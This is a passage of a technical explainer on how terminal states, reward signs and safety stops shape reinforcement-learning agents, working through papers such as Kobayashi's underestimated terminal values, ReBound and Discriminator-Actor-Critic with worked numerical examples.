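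Halfway to the goal, the potential is −0.5. Because the terminal potential is zero, stepping into lava there gives a shaping reward of +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about +0.12. The discounted shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to 1 whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so dying is never the best plan. Even so, this potential more than doubled deaths in early training.

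Adding a constant to all the non-terminal potentials can reverse the problem. With γ = 0.99, adding 10 lowers the reward by 0.1 for every ordinary step and by 10 for every terminating step. The best policy stays the same, but early in training, an agent may learn to avoid the goal along with the lava. Müller and Kudenko warn that their shifted potentials can steer exploration towards or away from all terminal states in this way.

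Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus for progress with no penalty for moving back. Under the straight-line potential, an agent could collect a discounted total of about 2 by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells, roughly as much as it would get for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with a bonus of this type learned the task.

If crashing earns a robot the highest return, potential-based shaping cannot fix this, because it preserves the ranking of policies. Müller and Kudenko similarly note that the incentive to finish at a goal has to come from the original reward. If every step has a reward of −1 and the goal adds nothing, ending in a pit two steps away gives a higher return than reaching a goal ten steps away, whatever potential the designer chooses.

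### Death as the end of all rewards

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves similar results for a very general class of agents. At each step, an agent chooses an action based on its whole history and receives a *percept*, made up of an observation and a reward. The probabilities of the possible percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no percepts and takes no actions. For example, if the probabilities after some action add up to 0.97, that action has a 3 per cent chance of killing the agent.

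Their Theorem 5 shows that this form of death is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with a reward of zero. Assigning the missing 3 per cent to a new "death" percept that repeats forever with zero reward adds only zero terms to the expected return, so the value of every policy stays the same. An agent whose percepts may stop therefore behaves as if its designer had given death a reward of zero, even though the model contains no such reward.

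The agent AIμ knows the true probabilities of its environment and maximises its expected discounted reward. According to Theorem 7, if rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ does not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. Such an action has a value of zero, and the theorem assumes that at least one available action has a non-zero value, which must be positive because rewards are never negative.

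When rewards are bounded and always negative, AIμ takes an action leading to certain, immediate death whenever one is available, because death has a value of zero and every other action has a negative value (Theorem 8). The rewards must be strictly negative because a policy that received only zero rewards would be as good as death.

Neither theorem covers actions that might kill the agent but are not certain to. Suppose γ = 0.99 and AIμ can choose a safe reward of 0.1 per step forever, which is worth 10. It can instead take an action that kills it half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, for an expected value of 50. The agent takes the risk, even though all its rewards are non-negative. When rewards can have either sign, the agent still compares expected values, so certain death is the best choice only when every alternative has a value below zero.

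Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst outcome into the best, because the reward for death stays at zero while the others move. This surprised Martin and colleagues because in the usual theory of such agents, where probabilities sum to one, adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the agent's behaviour. An explicit death state whose reward shifted with the rest would restore the original behaviour, just as the final reward does when a constant is added to the reward at each step.

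They tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent capable enough to destroy itself would do so instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

The theorems also depend on AIμ knowing its environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, has to learn about its environment and can reach different conclusions about death. Each time AIXI survives a risky step, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe. The only contrary evidence would be its own death, which it can't learn from. Its estimated chance of dying from the actions it takes goes to zero over time, whatever the true chance. A robot trained in repeated episodes avoids this problem because the algorithm continues to learn after each fall.

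### Wrong estimates and wrong objectives

AIXI's overconfidence is an *estimation error* because its estimates differ from the true expected returns under the stated rewards. When AIμ chooses death because all its rewards are negative, its estimates are correct. If its designer wanted it to survive, the fault is a *specification error*, meaning the stated objective ranks an unwanted behaviour above the intended one. More data or a better critic can correct an estimation error, but if the objective is badly specified, they only make the agent better at pursuing it.

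To find out which error is responsible, a designer can run the unwanted and the intended behaviours and add up the discounted rewards of each, without using the critic. For the robot with a step cost of 0.1 and a crash penalty of 2, the crash has the higher return, −2 compared with −2.7 for the walk to the goal, so the designer has to change the objective. If the penalty were 5 and the robot still crashed, the fault would lie in the estimates or in a failure to explore the route to the goal.

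Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for specification errors in reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars. One check tests whether the reward function ranks outcomes in the order people agree on. Another calculates how much risk the function would make an agent accept. A third detects unsafe reward shaping, which can change the best policy. Most of the reward functions they tested failed all or part of these checks.

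The ranking check fails for the walking robot. Most people would rank reaching the goal first, standing still second and crashing last, but the returns are −2.7, −10 and −2 respectively, so crashing ranks first. Raising the crash penalty to 50 corrects the order. Removing the step cost also corrects it, and discounting still gives the robot a reason to reach the goal quickly.

The right order can still permit too much risk. With a crash penalty of 50, suppose an attempt to reach the goal either succeeds in the usual time or ends in an immediate crash. The attempt is better than standing still if

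p × (−2.7) + (1 − p) × (−50) > −10

where p is the probability of success. The robot should therefore attempt the trip whenever p is above about 0.85. A designer who wants it to accept no more than a 1 per cent chance of crashing would need a penalty of about 735.

An estimation error can also hide a specification error. Suppose a designer wants a robot to stay upright, with no goal to reach, and sets a penalty of 0.1 for each step and 5 for a crash. Crashing is then better than standing forever, because its return is −5 rather than −10. But if training episodes stop after 50 steps and the program wrongly treats those stops as terminations, standing appears to be worth about −3.4, by the same calculation as for the earlier clockless critic, so the robot stays upright. When a programmer corrects the time-limit error, the robot learns to crash. The correction is still right, but the designer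 now has to raise the crash penalty above 10 or remove the step penalty.

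## What happens when a failure, collision or safety stop ends the episode?

If a robot learns to crash, its designer can change the value that the algorithm assigns to the state after the crash, rather than changing the rewards. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) proposes a way to set this value without the designer having to choose a number. The figures below come from the 2023 preprint; the journal version appeared in 2025.

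### The argument against zero

Kobayashi argues that zero, which software libraries usually assign as the value after termination because it seems neutral, is neutral only if rewards average zero. Negative rewards lead to termination bias, so the agent may keep repeating a failure, while positive rewards lead to survival bias, so the agent may keep searching for alternatives even after a success.

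Kobayashi designed the method to set the value after termination too low rather than too high, because a low value can lead to a needless search, which wastes time but may find a better solution, while a high value can teach the agent to fail, and it may never stop failing.

### A gradual move into the absorbing state

The method gives the absorbing state an unknown reward r_end on every step, so its value is V_end = r_end/(1 − γ). It then supposes that the agent enters this state gradually. After the terminating step, a share ζ of the agent still belongs to the ordinary task and the share 1 − ζ has reached the absorbing state. One step later, all of it has. Hence

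V(s) = r + γ[ζV(s′) + (1 − ζ)V_end]

V(s′) = ζr + (1 − ζ)r_end + γV_end

Solving the equation for V(s′) gives V_end without r_end. Substituting that into the equation for V(s) gives the ordinary bootstrapped target minus a correction U:

r + γV(s′) − U, where U = κ[r − (1 − γ)V(s′)] and κ = γζ(1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ(1 − γ))

U can be negative, in which case it would raise the target. Kobayashi replaces it with an upper bound that is never negative. The largest possible κ is

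κ_max = γ[(1 − √γ)/(1 − γ)]²

or about 0.249 when γ = 0.99. The method multiplies this by a setting λ between 0 and 1, which has nothing to do with the λ in GAE. All the experiments use λ = 0.5, the middle of the range. The bracket in U gives way to an expression built from two gaps:

D₁ = V(s′) − V(s) and D₂ = r/(1 − γ) − V(s)

γ max(D₁, 0) − min(D₁, 0) − γ min(D₂, 0) + max(D₂, 0)

This is close to |D₁| + |D₂|. D₁ measures how much the value changes on the last step, and D₂ compares the present value with receiving the present reward forever. If the agent has settled into a steady state, such as an arm resting at its target, both are zero and the correction disappears.

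The targets below are for a terminating step in two tasks, with γ = 0.99. "Ignore" means bootstrapping as though the episode had not ended, and "underest" is the new method.

| | Negative rewards | Positive rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Last reward r | −1 | 1 |
| V(s) | −50 | 50 |
| V(s′) | −60 | 40 |
| Target with zero | −1 | 1 |
| Target with ignore | −60.4 | 40.6 |
| Target with underest | −67.8 | 33.1 |

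The bound is much larger than U, the quantity it replaces. In the negative task, U is at most 0.1 in magnitude and would raise the target slightly, whereas the bound lowers it by 7.4. Nearly all of the correction therefore comes from the bound, which Kobayashi describes as heuristic, rather than from the reasoning about the absorbing state.

The method underestimates the value of a failure relative to "ignore", not "zero". With positive rewards, its target for a failure is 33.1, far above the 1 that "zero" gives. Compared with "zero", the method makes failure less attractive when rewards are negative but more attractive when they are positive.

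The result depends on V(s′), which the critic must estimate without data because no experience continues from a failed state. Suppose the values are stored in a table, the failed state's entry stays at its initial value of zero, and every step gives a reward of −1. The correction then subtracts 12.3, so a failing step is worth about −13.3. Continuing forever is worth −100, so failing is still the better choice for the agent. The method works only if a neural critic generalizes the low values of ordinary states to the failed state.

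### Results in simulation

Kobayashi compared zero, ignore and underest on two base algorithms, one derived from PPO and one from SAC. Each combination had 12 random seeds and 2,000 training episodes. Each seed's score was its median return over 100 episodes.

One task was to balance a two-part pendulum, whose episode ends if it falls. Another, Reacher, was to move the tip of a jointed arm to a target. Both ran in two simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet. To make rewards wholly positive or wholly negative, Kobayashi added 10 to every reward or subtracted 10 where necessary. The scores are evidently in the original units, since agents trained on negative rewards have positive scores. A selection of the results:

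| Task and sign of rewards | Base algorithm | Zero | Ignore | Underest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo pendulum, negative | PPO | 35.6 | 61.2 | 6,019.9 |
| MuJoCo pendulum, negative | SAC | 35.5 | 6,442.9 | 8,132.1 |
| MuJoCo pendulum, positive | PPO | 5,500.9 | 1,030.8 | 8,002.7 |
| PyBullet pendulum, positive | PPO | 8,341.4 | 1,915.8 | 5,976.2 |
| MuJoCo Reacher, positive | SAC | −15.2 | −6.1 | −7.2 |
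| MuJoCo Reacher, negative | PPO | −8.6 | −7.3 | −11.4 |

With negative rewards, zero failed completely on the pendulum and underest usually succeeded. Some underest seeds did far worse than others, and its result of 6,019.9 has a standard deviation of 4,171.5. With the SAC-based learner, just ignoring the termination achieved most of the gain.

Underest was not always better. It had the lowest score on the negative MuJoCo Reacher with the PPO-based learner, and it scored lower than the zero method on the positive PyBullet pendulum, where a positive reward already discourages falling. On a cart-and-pole task that rewarded only success, the SAC-based learner averaged 66.4 with underest and 134.7 with ignore, though scores for both varied enormously between seeds.

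Only the pendulum tests show what happens after a failure. Reacher episodes end only at a time limit, and in these simulations Kobayashi applied all three treatments to time limits as well as failures. The zero treatment therefore introduced the error that partial-episode bootstrapping corrects. The same applies to the tests on four dm_control tasks, which also run for a fixed time. On the cheetah task, the SAC-based learner scored 432.7 with zero, 709.2 with ignore and 692.6 with underest, so the extra underestimation gave no improvement over ordinary bootstrapping.

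### Did the agent fail, or did the objective change?

Kobayashi states that the offsets should not change the optimal policy, citing Ng and colleagues' 1999 theorem. The claim holds for Reacher, where every episode has the same length, but not for the pendulum, where the agent can end the episode early. For the claim to hold there, the designer must also add a matching final reward, which would be −990 at γ = 0.99.

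On the MuJoCo pendulum, the best learners scored about 9,358 over the standard 1,000 steps. If the designer subtracts 10 from the reward at each step, the same performance gives a return of 9,358 − 10,000 = −642. A score of 35.6 takes at least four steps, since the original reward never exceeds 10 per step. If the pendulum falls after four steps, its shifted return is 35.6 − 40 = −4.4. Discounting at 0.99 narrows the difference to roughly −64 against −4, but falling early still gives the higher return.

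The agents trained with zero thus learned the behavior they were rewarded for. Their consistency supports this reading, since the standard deviation of the 35.6 across 12 seeds was only 0.1. Every run found practically the same quick fall, which a corrupted critic would be unlikely to produce so reliably. The fault was a specification error, and using zero after termination was correct in the value calculation.

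Underest restored the intended behaviour by replacing the objective, but removing the reward offset would also have worked. With the original positive rewards and a terminal value of zero, the SAC-based learner scored 8,662.3, slightly more than the 8,132.1 it scored with underest on negative rewards. Kobayashi did not test a fixed penalty for falling, which would have been the natural comparison.

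Changing the objective this way makes sense when the sign of the rewards is an accident of the design. A designer may score a robot by its distance from a target without intending a crash to be a way to avoid further negative scores. A fixed penalty would need retuning whenever the reward scale or γ changed, whereas underest adjusts automatically to the critic's values. Underest would do harm where negative rewards are real costs and stopping is the right response, as with a pump that should shut down once its running costs exceed the value of its output. The designer also can't say how large a penalty the agent faces, because the size depends on the critic's estimate for a state from which the agent has never continued.

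### A robot that overloads its motors

Kobayashi also tested a real robot, a chain of five actuators hanging from a bar, which had to swing as widely as possible with all its joints moving together. Its state had 72 dimensions and its action had 10. An episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere, and otherwise stopped after 300 steps, about 15 seconds. This time the program bootstrapped at the time limit, so the treatments differed only when an episode ended in an overload.

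The rewards were always negative. The robot received about −4 per step for hanging motionless, and even perfect swinging could only bring the reward closer to zero. As with the shifted pendulum, ending the episode early gave a higher return under the stated objective. When the terminal value was set to zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as quickly as possible.

With ignore, it kept swinging hard and overloading. The reward did not include current, so an overload carried no penalty, and each one also cut data collection short. Only underest produced synchronised swinging while keeping the current down. The test had three trials per method, with results shown as curves, so it demonstrates that the method can work on hardware but gives little evidence of how often. The experiment did not include a penalty on high current, which would have built the requirement directly into the reward.

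### When a supervisor stops the agent

The motor limit was a fixed rule. A human supervisor's reasons for stopping a machine are harder to write down, so an agent may have to infer them from the stops themselves. In 2022, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, modelled a passenger who grows uncomfortable in a self-driving car. Each action adds a hidden cost c, and the probability that the passenger ends the episode at a given step is

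1/(1 + exp(−(total cost so far − b)))

where b sets the passenger's initial patience. With b = 6, the chance is about 0.2 per cent before any costs and 12 per cent once they total 4. After the stop, the agent receives zero reward for the rest of the episode.

Rewards in this model are never negative, so the agent already has a reason to avoid being stopped, but it has difficulty identifying which actions bring a stop closer. Termination depends on the whole history, so an agent that sees only the present road cannot distinguish a patient passenger from one about to give up. Tennenholtz and colleagues estimate the hidden costs from both the steps that ended episodes and those that did not, and add the running total to the agent's state. They also replace the fixed discount with the estimated probability that the episode will continue.

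In a driving game where the passenger secretly disliked collecting coins, this method earned an average reward of 8.7 over five seeds. An ordinary policy-gradient learner earned 5.3, and the same learner with a fixed penalty for being stopped earned 5.9. The researchers then trained a simulated passenger on 512 examples of when people would stop the car, supplied by five people who judged recorded driving. With this passenger, the three methods scored 8.3, 4.9 and 7.4, respectively. In small versions of Atari games, adding a fixed penalty to the new method raised its score on Space Invaders from 9.7 to 11.8 but lowered it on Breakout from 8.2 to 5.1.

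Treating the stop as a real end is right for this passenger, because the passenger will still be in the car after training. Many supervisors, however, watch only during training. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* studies that case with an emergency stop on a simulated lunar lander. The lander starts with a moderately good *prior policy* learned by imitation, which training then improves. A simulated expert presses the stop whenever the lander's action is worse than the best action by more than a set margin. A stop gives a reward of −1, every other step gives 0, and the objective also penalises the lander for straying from the prior policy.

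A control experiment isolated the effect of ending the episode by setting the reward for a stop to zero while marking each stop as a termination. Nothing in the stated rewards favoured a change in policy, but the lander learned to avoid stops, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. The evidence is a set of training curves for one task, with no final percentage.

The rule about positive and negative remaining rewards explains this. The objective still included the terms that tie the policy to the prior and keep its actions varied, and ending an episode removed their later contributions. The lander moved away from stops, which suggests that those contributions were positive on balance. Suppose the critic's estimate for the next state is 20 and a stop has its normal reward of −1. The target is −1 with termination and −1 + 0.99 × 20 = 18.8 with truncation. Termination therefore adds a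 penalty of 19.8, almost 20 times the one the designer chose.

The researchers therefore treated stops as truncations, so that the supervisor's signal would shape behaviour but not change the task. This suits their purpose because they test the finished policy without a supervisor.

An agent that learns to avoid safety stops does not necessarily learn to land well. If the supervisor intervenes only when the lander descends too fast near the ground, the lander can avoid every stop by never approaching the ground. In one test, an earlier method that learns only to avoid interventions landed successfully 62 per cent of the time, against 99 per cent for the method that also uses the prior policy. When the simulated supervisor reacted 32 steps late, the figures were 1 and 99 per cent. These comparisons measure how much the prior policy helps, but they do not isolate the effect of treating a stop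 as termination rather than truncation.

Treating a stop as truncation corrects the target, but the agent still gets no experience of what would have happened next. When false alarms were so frequent that 99 per cent of otherwise good episodes would have contained one, the better method succeeded only 61 per cent of the time, because the lander rarely experienced the later part of a flight. The value used for bootstrapping may also be a guess unless the lander sometimes reaches the state where the stop occurred without being stopped.

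### When driving resumes after a collision

A small car that hits a soft wall can reverse and drive on. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) uses this to train one-tenth-scale cars without a person to reposition them. A learned policy drives, and after each collision a fixed controller takes over until the car has been clear of the walls for 30 steps. Most earlier work of this kind treated the collision as a termination, even though the car was about to continue.

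The explicit reward is the car's speed, as a fraction of 10 metres per second, minus 10 times that fraction if the action causes a collision. On a laboratory track with a limit of 3 metres per second, the stated penalty is therefore at most 3. Far from any collision, the measured return on the simulated track was about 26. Treating the collision as terminal discards whatever return would have followed recovery, so the true penalty may be many times the stated one. Honda and colleagues call this lost return the "hidden collision penalty". It is largest when recovery is fast, because more return is then lost.

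Their method, ReBound, treats the collision and the recovery as one long step. If the recovery lasts k steps and earns no reward, the target is

r + γᵏ⁺¹V(state after recovery)

An earlier method called RISC counts the recovery as if it took no time, which gives r + γV(state after recovery). The average recovery took 38 steps. With γ = 0.99 and a return of 26 after recovery, the three targets are:

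| Treatment of the collision | Target |
|---|---|
| Termination | r |
| Instant recovery | r + 25.7 |
| ReBound | r + 17.6 |

ReBound charges the car for the time it loses, about a third of the later return, in addition to the stated penalty.

The main experiments used TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans a few steps ahead with a learned model and uses its critic to estimate the return beyond that. Honda and colleagues trained agents with five random seeds on each of three simulated tracks and tested each agent from ten starting points. A test stopped at the first collision or after 500 steps. The table gives the average return, with the share of tests ending in a collision in brackets.

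| Method | LabTrack-Sim | MoscowRaceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 52.9 (70%) | 136.3 (87%) | 161.9 (73%) |
| Instant recovery | 11.1 (100%) | 84.5 (100%) | 52.7 (100%) |
| ReBound target alone | 47.4 (50%) | 130.6 (97%) | 83.9 (93%) |
| ReBound with reward centring | 139.7 (3%) | 234.8 (30%) | 220.7 (33%) |

Using the target alone gave a lower average return than termination on all three tracks. The improvement appeared only with *reward centring*, which keeps the critic's value estimates small by subtracting a running average of the reward from every step, including the steps spent recovering. Subtracting this offset doesn't change the best policy here because the task continues after a collision, but it could if collisions ended the episode. Centring combined with termination also did badly, and on LabTrack-Sim the car drove at only 0.59 metres per second.

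So the corrected objective mattered, but it needed a critic able to learn it. ReBound performed better even though the tests stopped at a collision, which is closer to the termination method's objective than to ReBound's. This suggests that ReBound's advantage comes partly from easier learning. Honda and colleagues found some evidence for this by comparing critics on identical data. The return under termination drops almost to zero just before a collision, and the trained critic smoothed out that drop. The return under ReBound dips only slightly, and its critic followed the dip more closely.

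In a separate test, small critics badly overvalued collisions with long recoveries, although their estimates correctly fell as recovery time increased. The researchers varied the recovery time and measured the share of the later return that remained in the critic's estimate. With 30 steps of recovery, the share was 80 per cent, close to the correct 74. With 640 steps, it was 31 per cent, although exact discounting would leave less than 0.2 per cent.

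On a real track, the car trained with ReBound averaged 2.00 metres per second and a return of 68.3 over ten runs that continued through collisions. The car trained with termination averaged 1.36 metres per second and a return of 3.9. Each method had only one training run, so chance may account for part of the gap. When the researchers applied the ReBound target to SAC, returns rose on two simulated tracks and fell on the third, from 256.5 to 186.8. ReBound assumes that every collision is recoverable and that the recovery controller never changes.

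### Violations that shorten the horizon

Some failures come in degrees. A walking body may put slightly too much force on a leg, or far too much, without falling in either case. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives each step a continuation factor α between 0 and 1 and applies it to both the reward and the discount. The target becomes

α[r + γV(s′)], with α = exp(−λ × total violation on this step)

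Here λ sets how strongly violations reduce the target. With λ = 0.2, a reward of 1 and a next state worth 60, a step with no violation has a target of 60.4. A total violation of 1 lowers it to 49.5, and a violation of 10 lowers it to 8.2. The agent learns as though the violation had, with probability 1 − α, ended the task just before the reward arrived, but the body keeps walking and the simulation does not reset.

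The idea resembles the discount that Tennenholtz and colleagues use for the impatient passenger, except that their agent estimates the chance of a stop from experience, whereas here the designer decides how much each violation counts.

The scheme relies on non-negative rewards. If the reward is −1 and the next state is worth −60, a violation of 1 raises the target from −60.4 to −49.5, so breaking the limit looks like an improvement. A constant survival bonus can be derived by requiring the agent to survive, with at least a chosen probability, until a random time that has probability 1 − γ of arriving at each successive step. Enforcing this requirement amounts to adding a constant η to the reward before multiplying by α, because the agent collects the constant only while it survives.

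In the walking experiments, the reward was 1 minus muscular effort, and the 1 already served as that bonus. The bodies had 18, 22 and 90 muscles, and limits on speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use determined α. The researchers compared the method with one that adjusts the weight on effort during training. They scored both by the share of the gait cycle within one standard deviation of human measurements, using three seeds. On the 90-muscle body, the best scores were nearly equal, at 62.9 and 64.6 per cent, but the new method reached its best after 21 million steps and the older one after 90 million. Neither method simply ended the episode at a violation, so the result does not show that shortening the horizon beats ordinary termination.

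A multiplicative penalty also differs from a budget, because once a run's survival probability is near zero, further violations barely change it. If λ = 0.2 and one run in ten has a total violation of 50 while the rest have none, the overall survival probability is about 90 per cent. Raising the bad run's violation to 5,000 would leave that probability almost unchanged but increase the average violation from 5 to 500. On Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark whose tasks set budgets for total cost, the method reduced violations overall but failed on the CarButton task, where it either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward. The method discourages actions with a low α but never forbids them, so it does not guarantee safety.

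### Choosing a treatment

Each treatment gives the failing step a different target and implies a different account of what comes next.

| Treatment | Target for the failing step | Assumed life after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero after termination | r | No later reward counts |
| Failure penalty p | r − p | A loss fixed in advance, then nothing |
| Survival bonus b on every step | r + b | Nothing, so the agent forfeits all later bonuses |
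| Chosen terminal value v | r + γv | A constant (1 − γ)v on every later step |
| Kobayashi's correction | r + γV(s′) − correction | Somewhat worse than carrying on from the failed state |
| Truncation | r + γV(s′) | The task would have carried on from the same state |
| Continued interaction | r + γᵏ⁺¹V(after recovery) | The task resumes after k steps |
| Shortened horizon | α[r + γV(s′)] | The task carries on with probability α |

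Several of these are equivalent. A terminal value of v has the same effect as a failure penalty of −γv, and by the earlier offset formula, a survival bonus of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 acts like a penalty of 9.9 at every termination. The bonus therefore penalises successful endings too, such as a robot leaving through the door. When an episode can end well, a failure penalty works better because the designer can apply it only to falls.

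The remaining choices depend on whether the machine could have continued. If a fall breaks the robot, the episode truly ends, and the designer has to choose a penalty for the breakage. If a hoist catches the robot during training only to avoid repairs, the task still contains a fall, so bootstrapping from the moment of the catch would treat the robot as if it could have continued in mid-air. Truncation is appropriate when a supervisor interrupts a machine that could have carried on. If the robot gets up by itself, the algorithm can learn the value after recovery from data, and the designer needs to specify only the penalty for direct damage.

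A single task may also need different targets for different collisions. A racing car can scrape a wall and recover, or it can break an axle. The program can use the recovery target for the scrape and a terminal target for the broken axle, and the critic will average them by how often each occurs. If the later return is 17.6 after a recovery and zero after a wreck, and 5 per cent of collisions wreck the car, the expected later return is 0.95 × 17.6, or about 16.7. The designer then subtracts the cost of a new axle from the reward for the crash that broke it.

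## What changes when the reward is learned from demonstrations?

In the sections so far, a designer wrote the rewards and could take into account that the value after a terminal state is zero. In *imitation learning*, the designer supplies recordings of an expert instead of rewards. Some methods learn a reward function from those recordings and then train the agent with a standard algorithm, including its terminal mask. The learned rewards may all be positive or all be negative for reasons unrelated to the task.

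### A classifier as the reward

Ho and Ermon introduced *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) in 2016. It alternates between training a *discriminator* and training the learner's policy. The discriminator is a classifier that takes a state and an action and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner's reward rises with D, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the policy to collect more reward. The discriminator then trains on the learner's new behaviour, so the rewards keep changing. If the learner matched the expert exactly, the best possible discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere.

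Methods of this kind turn D into a reward in three common ways, shown here with natural logarithms:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

D and 1 − D both lie between 0 and 1, so their logarithms are negative. This makes log D always negative and −log(1 − D) always positive. All three formulas increase with D, so they give the same ranking of steps by how much they look like the expert's. They differ in whether taking another step is better than ending the episode, which counts as zero. Using −log(1 − D) therefore creates a survival bias, and using log D creates a termination bias, even before the discriminator is trained on any demonstrations.

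Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested how much the reward formula alone contributes to the learner's score. They fixed an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5, so −log(1 − D) gave a reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever the learner did. On the simulated hopper, the learner still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. A hopper that stays upright for the full 1,000 steps would get about that much from the task's survival bonus alone. The learner also outscored *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly, although the demonstrations for cloning contained only every twentieth step.

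The difference of the two logarithms can take either sign, but this does not solve the problem early in training, when the discriminator can easily recognise an unskilled learner. If D is 0.1 for most of the learner's steps, each of those steps has a reward of about −2.2. At γ = 0.99, continuing like that forever is worth about −220, whereas falling over ends the episode and gives a value of zero from then on. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained on this reward commonly end episodes early and do not go on to imitate the expert.

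These biases are specification errors, but the learning method introduced them and the designer may not know they are there.

### A loop that beats the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with two ordinary states, s₁ and s₂, and a goal. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The learner can also go back from s₂ to s₁. If it does so once, its path is s₁, s₂, s₁, s₂, goal.

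A fully trained discriminator outputs the expert's frequency for a step, divided by the sum of the expert's and the learner's frequencies:

| Step | Expert's frequency | Learner's frequency | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| s₂ back to s₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ to the goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With γ = 0.99, the two paths have these returns:

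Direct: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78

Loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 ≈ 2.44

The step back gives no reward, but it lets the learner collect the 0.69 again and delays the last reward by only two steps. The paper gives the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base divides every reward by 2.3, so the returns become 0.77 and 1.06, and the loop's return is still 37 per cent higher.

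The direct path is better only if the reward for going from s₁ to s₂ is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, that limit is 2 per cent of the goal's reward. The reward for going from s₁ to s₂ is 63 per cent of the goal's reward here, so the direct path is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

These rewards are a snapshot, since the discriminator would adjust as the learner changed its path. But a better discriminator would not necessarily help. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider an ideal one that gives a fixed reward R for the expert's action and 0 for anything else. One step from the goal, finishing earns R. If the learner instead alternates between a wrong action and the expert action that undoes it, it earns

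γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

This is at least R whenever γ is 0.618 or more. At γ = 0.99 it is about 50R.

### A learned reward for the absorbing state

The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC) is to have the discriminator score the end of the episode too. Whenever an episode reaches a terminal state, the program adds a transition from the absorbing state to itself to the data. The absorbing state is represented by zeros and an extra indicator set to 1. The discriminator scores this transition like any other, and the critic learns the absorbing state's value by bootstrapping through it. The absorbing state gets a high reward if experts finish their episodes and the learner does not, and a low reward if the learner falls and only its episodes end.

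In the looping example, this gives the expert's run three entries and the learner's run five. D becomes 5/11 for the step from s₁ to s₂, and 5/8 for both the step to the goal and the absorbing state. The corresponding rewards are 0.61, 0.98 and 0.98, and the learner receives the absorbing state's reward on every step after the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of those repeated rewards is 98.1, measured from the first one.

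Direct: 1.58 + 0.99² × 98.1 ≈ 97.7

Loop: 2.15 + 0.99⁴ × 98.1 ≈ 96.4

The loop still collects more before the goal, but the delay now costs more than it gains.

If r_a is the absorbing state's reward, the return from the final step is

r + γr_a/(1 − γ)

This has the same form as the final reward that cancels a reward offset. If an untrained discriminator also outputs 0.5 for the absorbing state, the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69 at every step forever under every plan, so the bias disappears.

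A program could use γr_a/(1 − γ) in the target instead of bootstrapping. Kostrikov and colleagues tried this and found it "much less stable", but gave no measurements or reason. One plausible cause is that the formula multiplies the discriminator's latest output by 99 when γ is 0.99. If r_a changes by 0.1 between updates, the target jumps by 9.9, whereas a critic that bootstraps adjusts gradually.

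The method also needs data on why each demonstration ended. Suppose the expert's recordings all end at a recording limit, while the learner's runs end at the goal. Then only the learner's data contain the absorbing state, and the discriminator will treat finishing the task as evidence that a run came from the learner.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block against another. Given 600 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality, GAIL with −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state failed completely, while DAC soon learned to imitate them. The published version of DAC also uses a different reward, log D − log(1 − D), so the missing absorbing state may not explain the whole gap. The paper also compares results with and without the learned absorbing reward, but reports them only as curves. Its best-known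 result, a tenfold average reduction in interaction with the environment, comes from reusing stored experience, so it is not evidence for the absorbing state.

### Several ways to finish

DAC gives every ending the same absorbing state. In the worked example, that state accounts for about 96 of the direct path's return of 97.7. If s₁ also had a second exit that the expert never uses, and the rewards stayed the same, leaving through it would earn nothing for the step itself and 0.99 × 98.1 ≈ 97.1 afterwards. The correct route's return would be only 0.6 higher, so a small error in the critic could reverse the ranking.

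Jena and colleagues raise this objection and propose a simpler remedy. They call a reward that can take either sign *neutral*, and recommend log D − log(1 − D) without an absorbing state. Their argument again assumes an ideal discriminator, which now gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other. An agent that loops one step from the goal earns −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ), which is always less than the R it would earn by finishing. If it leaves by a wrong exit instead, it earns −R.

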